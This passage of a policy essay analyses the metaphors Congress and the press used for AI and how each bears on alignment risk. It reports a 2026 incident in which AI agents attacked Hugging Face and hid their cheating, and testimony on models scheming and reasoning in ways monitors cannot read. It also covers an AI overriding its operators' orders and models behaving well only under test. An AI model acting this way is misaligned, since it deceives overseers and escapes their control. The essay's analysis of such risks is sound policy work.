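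Leach places the remarks about genies and the gold rush under the second belief, that AI is inevitable. The third belief, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies build technology that promotes American values and must stay ahead of foreign rivals. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, described the approach to regulation as state-driven in China, rights-driven in Europe and market-driven in America, and warned senators against the Chinese model. Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and wanted AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

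The study is less reliable on how far industry dominated the hearings. Leach counts 21 witnesses in the method section and the appendix, but 16 in the results, ten of them representing industry. The appendix lists eight witnesses under the technology industry alone, three under both industry and academia or research, and two who used to work in industry. Industry's share could be anywhere from 38% to 62%, depending on who counts as industry. The higher figure includes Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the letter calling for a pause.

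Leach is a critic of the industry and accepts the view that language models are stochastic parrots that copy rather than learn. The study quotes representative passages but doesn't report how often each belief came up, so readers have to trust the selection. Some conclusions are also too strong. Leach says that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that slowed AI or limited its developers' power, but both had supported licences that a government could revoke.

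The three beliefs still help explain why alignment risk got little attention. A senator who expects AI to cure cancer, thinks nobody can stop it and fears losing to China has three reasons not to slow it down. Leach is concerned with present harms such as discrimination and environmental damage, and the study attributes their neglect mainly to promises of future benefits. It therefore offers little support for the separate claim that warnings of extinction drew attention away from them.

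### From "Less Hype, More Help" to "Rogue AI"

In 2026 Congress discussed AI in very different terms from one hearing to the next. On March 3 Ted Budd, a Republican, chaired a Senate hearing called "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* called AI "a technology as transformative as the internet". The comparison suggests that AI is a useful invention that government should help to spread. In his opening statement, published by the committee, Budd said that AI would make many workplaces safer. "Safety" here meant something AI could do for people, which is different from what AI safety researchers mean by the word.

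Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) described the hearing as a deliberate move away from doomsday scenarios. Three of its four witnesses came from companies, and they talked about helping doctors, running factories and building robots. In June the Senate Banking Committee titled its own hearing "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance", according to PBS News' *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (2026). The title a chairman gives a hearing affects which witnesses seem suitable, though it doesn't determine what members ask.

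A House roundtable on April 16 was gloomier, although its subject was "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reproduced by Rep. Dave Min's office, quoted Eli Crane, a Republican, asking whether the country, in "this AI race", might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Crane used the race metaphor but also questioned where the race was heading. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied with the black-box argument, though he didn't use the phrase. He said that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work".

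Other members at the roundtable raised present harms and misuse, including sensitive government data in chatbots, AI-generated pornography of real people and energy use. John McGuire worried that an AI system might prevent American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached its own moral conclusion. Most people who warn about loss of control have different examples in mind, but his question was also about a system that puts its own judgement above its operators' orders.

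On September 30, the Senate Homeland Security Committee held a hearing devoted to alignment risk, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (*Rogue AI*, 2026). Hawley, now a subcommittee chairman, had invited Altman, who declined. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, and called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that more ambitious effort (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, told senators that researchers were already seeing "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing another goal. "These are our warning shots," he said.

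"Rogue" makes clear that the agents did something their developer hadn't authorised. But people usually apply the word to an exception, such as a rogue trader at an otherwise honest bank. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, but a senator who pictures one bad agent may look for a way to remove it instead of asking how the developer trained the others.

Hawley used a plainer word for AI agents: "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He argued that makers should pay for the damage caused by reckless design, and he was preparing a bill that would make developers liable for it and users liable for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor, explained that existing criminal law might not be enough because hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for people. Treating an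 agent as a product avoids that problem, because a court can hold the manufacturer responsible without deciding what the product intended.

Hawley wanted lawsuits long before he called AI agents a product. In May 2023, after comparing AI with the printing press and the atom bomb, he asked the witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" His examples then were false medical and election information, whereas in 2026 they were agents crashing an emergency room or shutting down a bank. His remedy stayed much the same while his metaphor and the dangers he described changed, as one would expect if legislators often choose a remedy first and then find words for it.

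The senators still disagreed about China. Joni Ernst said that if the United States paused, China wouldn't. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy. So talk of a race no longer kept alignment risk off the agenda, but it still gave some senators a reason not to act.

The attack on Hugging Face probably did more than any metaphor to put alignment risk on the agenda. Senators heard about genies and reckless bulls in 2023 but didn't hold a hearing like this one until two months after the documented attack. However, the sessions had different chairmen, committees and purposes, so they don't allow a clean before-and-after comparison. Some of the discussion was also private. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders planned a closed briefing for senators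 on September 16 with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the attack.

### Alarm in the news

Studies of news coverage use much larger samples, but their categories rarely match alignment risk. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz came closest in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They examined New York Times coverage from 1986 to 2016 and counted fear of losing control of AI separately from worries about military uses, ethics and jobs. Coverage of AI rose sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but fear of losing control had grown in recent years. It grew before "stochastic parrot" was coined and before "frontier" acquired its current policy meaning, so neither term can have started the growth.

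*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, a 2019 study by Ching-Hua Chuan and two colleagues, examined five major newspapers from 2009 to 2018. It found that journalists mentioned benefits more often than risks but were more specific about the risks. A count of all risks combined can't show how much of the coverage concerned AI systems acting against their developers' intentions.

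In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund analysed more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles published in the six months before and after the chatbot's release in November 2022. Media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the release, and journalists associated AI more closely with danger. This is good evidence of general alarm, but the increase can't be credited to any particular metaphor, because those months also included the pause letter and many stories about what the new chatbots could do.

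Two incidents discussed at the September 2026 hearing show why the categories matter. At Hugging Face, agents attacked a company without anyone telling them to. In Monterrey, Mexico, an attacker used an AI system to rapidly try thousands of passwords on a water utility's network, but failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A newspaper could describe both as AI hacking, and a simple count would treat them alike, even though the first is evidence of alignment risk and the second is misuse. A better study would have people read each article and record who or what had chosen the harmful action, then check whether the results differed for articles that used a particular metaphor.

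### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of the comparisons with nuclear war and pandemics say they draw attention away from people AI is already harming. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that predictions of doom move governments' focus toward "speculative long-term risks rather than present-day interventions". They compared a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop faster; and the research philosophy of DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded. Their close reading can show what each group wants, but not whether one group's warnings have reduced attention to another's.

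The comparison also suggests that the two groups of critics have more in common than the charge implies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to be able to halt dangerous development, and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems even when companies can build them. Andreessen, by contrast, regards regulation as an obstacle to progress. A law that gave people more power to say no to an AI company might satisfy some of both groups' demands.

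In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a more direct test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

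This is strong evidence against a simple version of the charge, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. Critics can reply that governments have limited time and money. A committee with one free afternoon has to choose between fraud and extinction, even though people can worry about both. Reading a few headlines is also a much weaker influence than years of lobbying, conferences and research grants.

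The evidence from policy agendas is mixed. The 2023 Bletchley summit concentrated on frontier AI, but the Senate hearing that May spent most of its time on present harms, and none of the 18 American state reports covered AI systems pursuing aims of their own. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves say that concern about present harms influenced the EU's AI Act. By 2026 some legislators were addressing present harms and the risks of advanced AI together. According to Roll Call, a bill by Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for "adverse AI incidents", which could include loss of control, use by foreign adversaries, and serious damage to civil liberties or the labour market.

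Researchers could test this better by using budgets to check whether agencies that took on extreme risks then assigned fewer people to discrimination or consumer fraud than similar agencies that did not. Without such figures, the charge that extreme risks drew attention away from these problems is plausible for events such as the Bletchley summit but unproven for government as a whole.

### Did playing AI down delay preparation?

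The opposite charge is that people who described AI as a parrot or a mere tool gave legislators an excuse to wait. In 2023, Emily Bender told Congress that existential risk was a distraction, and William Dally of Nvidia called uncontrollable general intelligence science fiction. Waiting looks worse after the September hearing, where Hobbhahn told senators that researchers had already observed a model reasoning in language that people couldn't fully understand, and that they had no reliable way to monitor it. Governments would have been better placed if they had funded research on that problem in 2023.

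PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026) noted that Congress had yet to agree on meaningful safeguards in September 2026. But Congress had also failed to pass a national privacy law, and supporting one did not require a theory of machine intelligence. In 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley took the dangers of AI seriously enough to propose licences, and their plan did not become law either. Industry opposition, fear of China and the ordinary difficulty of passing a bill could all explain the delay without the parrot metaphor.

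The people who played AI down also wanted different things. Bender asked for disclosure and accountability, Altman asked for a licensing agency, and Dally doubted that anyone could contain AI. Blaming them all for the same inaction would be unfair. The charge of inaction is most convincing when applied to funding for research and for tests of deception.

### Comparing the metaphors

The table applies the three questions about alignment risk to each metaphor. The verdicts apply to each word's ordinary meaning and the remedy people most often attach to it. "Insider" does best. "Tool" and "race" do worst, because "tool" draws attention away from the system's conduct and "race" makes any check look like a way to fall behind.

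| Metaphor | Can the system itself cause harm? | Checks before or after release? | Could the remedy detect misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic parrot | Only by mistake. It allows for false or prejudiced text but gives no reason to expect deception. | Mostly before. Its authors wanted developers to document data before training. | No. A record of the data doesn't show what a model has learned to pursue. |
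| Frontier | Only by definition. Researchers had to add evasion of control to a word that means a leading edge. | Before. The 2023 proposal called for checks from development onwards. | Possibly. Tests can look for deception, but a model may recognise them. |
| Nutrition label | No. Ingredients don't choose what to do. | Before. Buyers need the label when they choose a product. | Unlikely. A model may earn good scores by behaving well only under test. |
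| Black box | Yes. Nobody can rule out behaviour that they can't predict. | Before. Engineers who can't predict a model's behaviour have to test it. | Partly. Researchers may find signs of deception inside, but finding none proves little. |
| Cambrian explosion | Rarely. Predators evolved too, but speakers usually mention only variety and growth. | Neither. Nobody licenses evolution. | No. The metaphor comes with no remedy. |
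| Genie | Yes. A genie acts for itself once it is out. | Before, in principle. Most speakers use the word to say it is too late. | No. Keeping a bottle shut reveals nothing about the genie. |
| Gold rush | No. The danger comes from the miners, because gold is inert. | Either. A sheriff can refuse a permit or arrest a thief. | Unlikely. A company that cuts no corners can still train a misaligned model. |
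| Race | No. The danger is that a rival wins. | Neither. Every check looks like lost time. | No. Being ahead doesn't show that a system is under control. |
| Nuclear weapon | No. A bomb has no aims of its own. | Before. Inspectors try to find the material before anyone builds a weapon. | No. Counting processors doesn't reveal how a model will behave. |
| Nuclear reactor | Yes. A reactor can run out of control against everyone's wishes. | Both. Operators need a licence first, and inspectors stay on site. | Partly. Inspectors on site may notice odd behaviour, but reactors don't hide their faults. |
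| Dangerous pathogen | Yes. A virus spreads without instructions. | Before. Laboratories install containment before the work starts. | Partly. Tests can reveal dangerous abilities, but a virus can't recognise a test and a model may. |
| Insider | Yes. An insider can misuse legitimate access and conceal it. | Both. Companies limit access at the start and keep monitoring afterwards. | Most likely. Records that the model can't alter may expose it, if someone reads them in time. |
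| Tool | No. Responsibility lies with whoever uses it. | After. The rules apply when people put it to use. | No. Checking the user doesn't reveal what the system does unasked. |
| Product | Partly. A defect can cause harm that nobody intended. | Either. Some products need approval before sale, while lawsuits follow an injury. | Only sometimes. Ordinary safety tests catch open misbehaviour but may miss concealment. |
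| Rogue agent | Yes. The word means that the agent has escaped its authority. | After. People call an agent rogue once it has disobeyed. | Partly. An investigation can explain a known incident but may miss an undiscovered one. |
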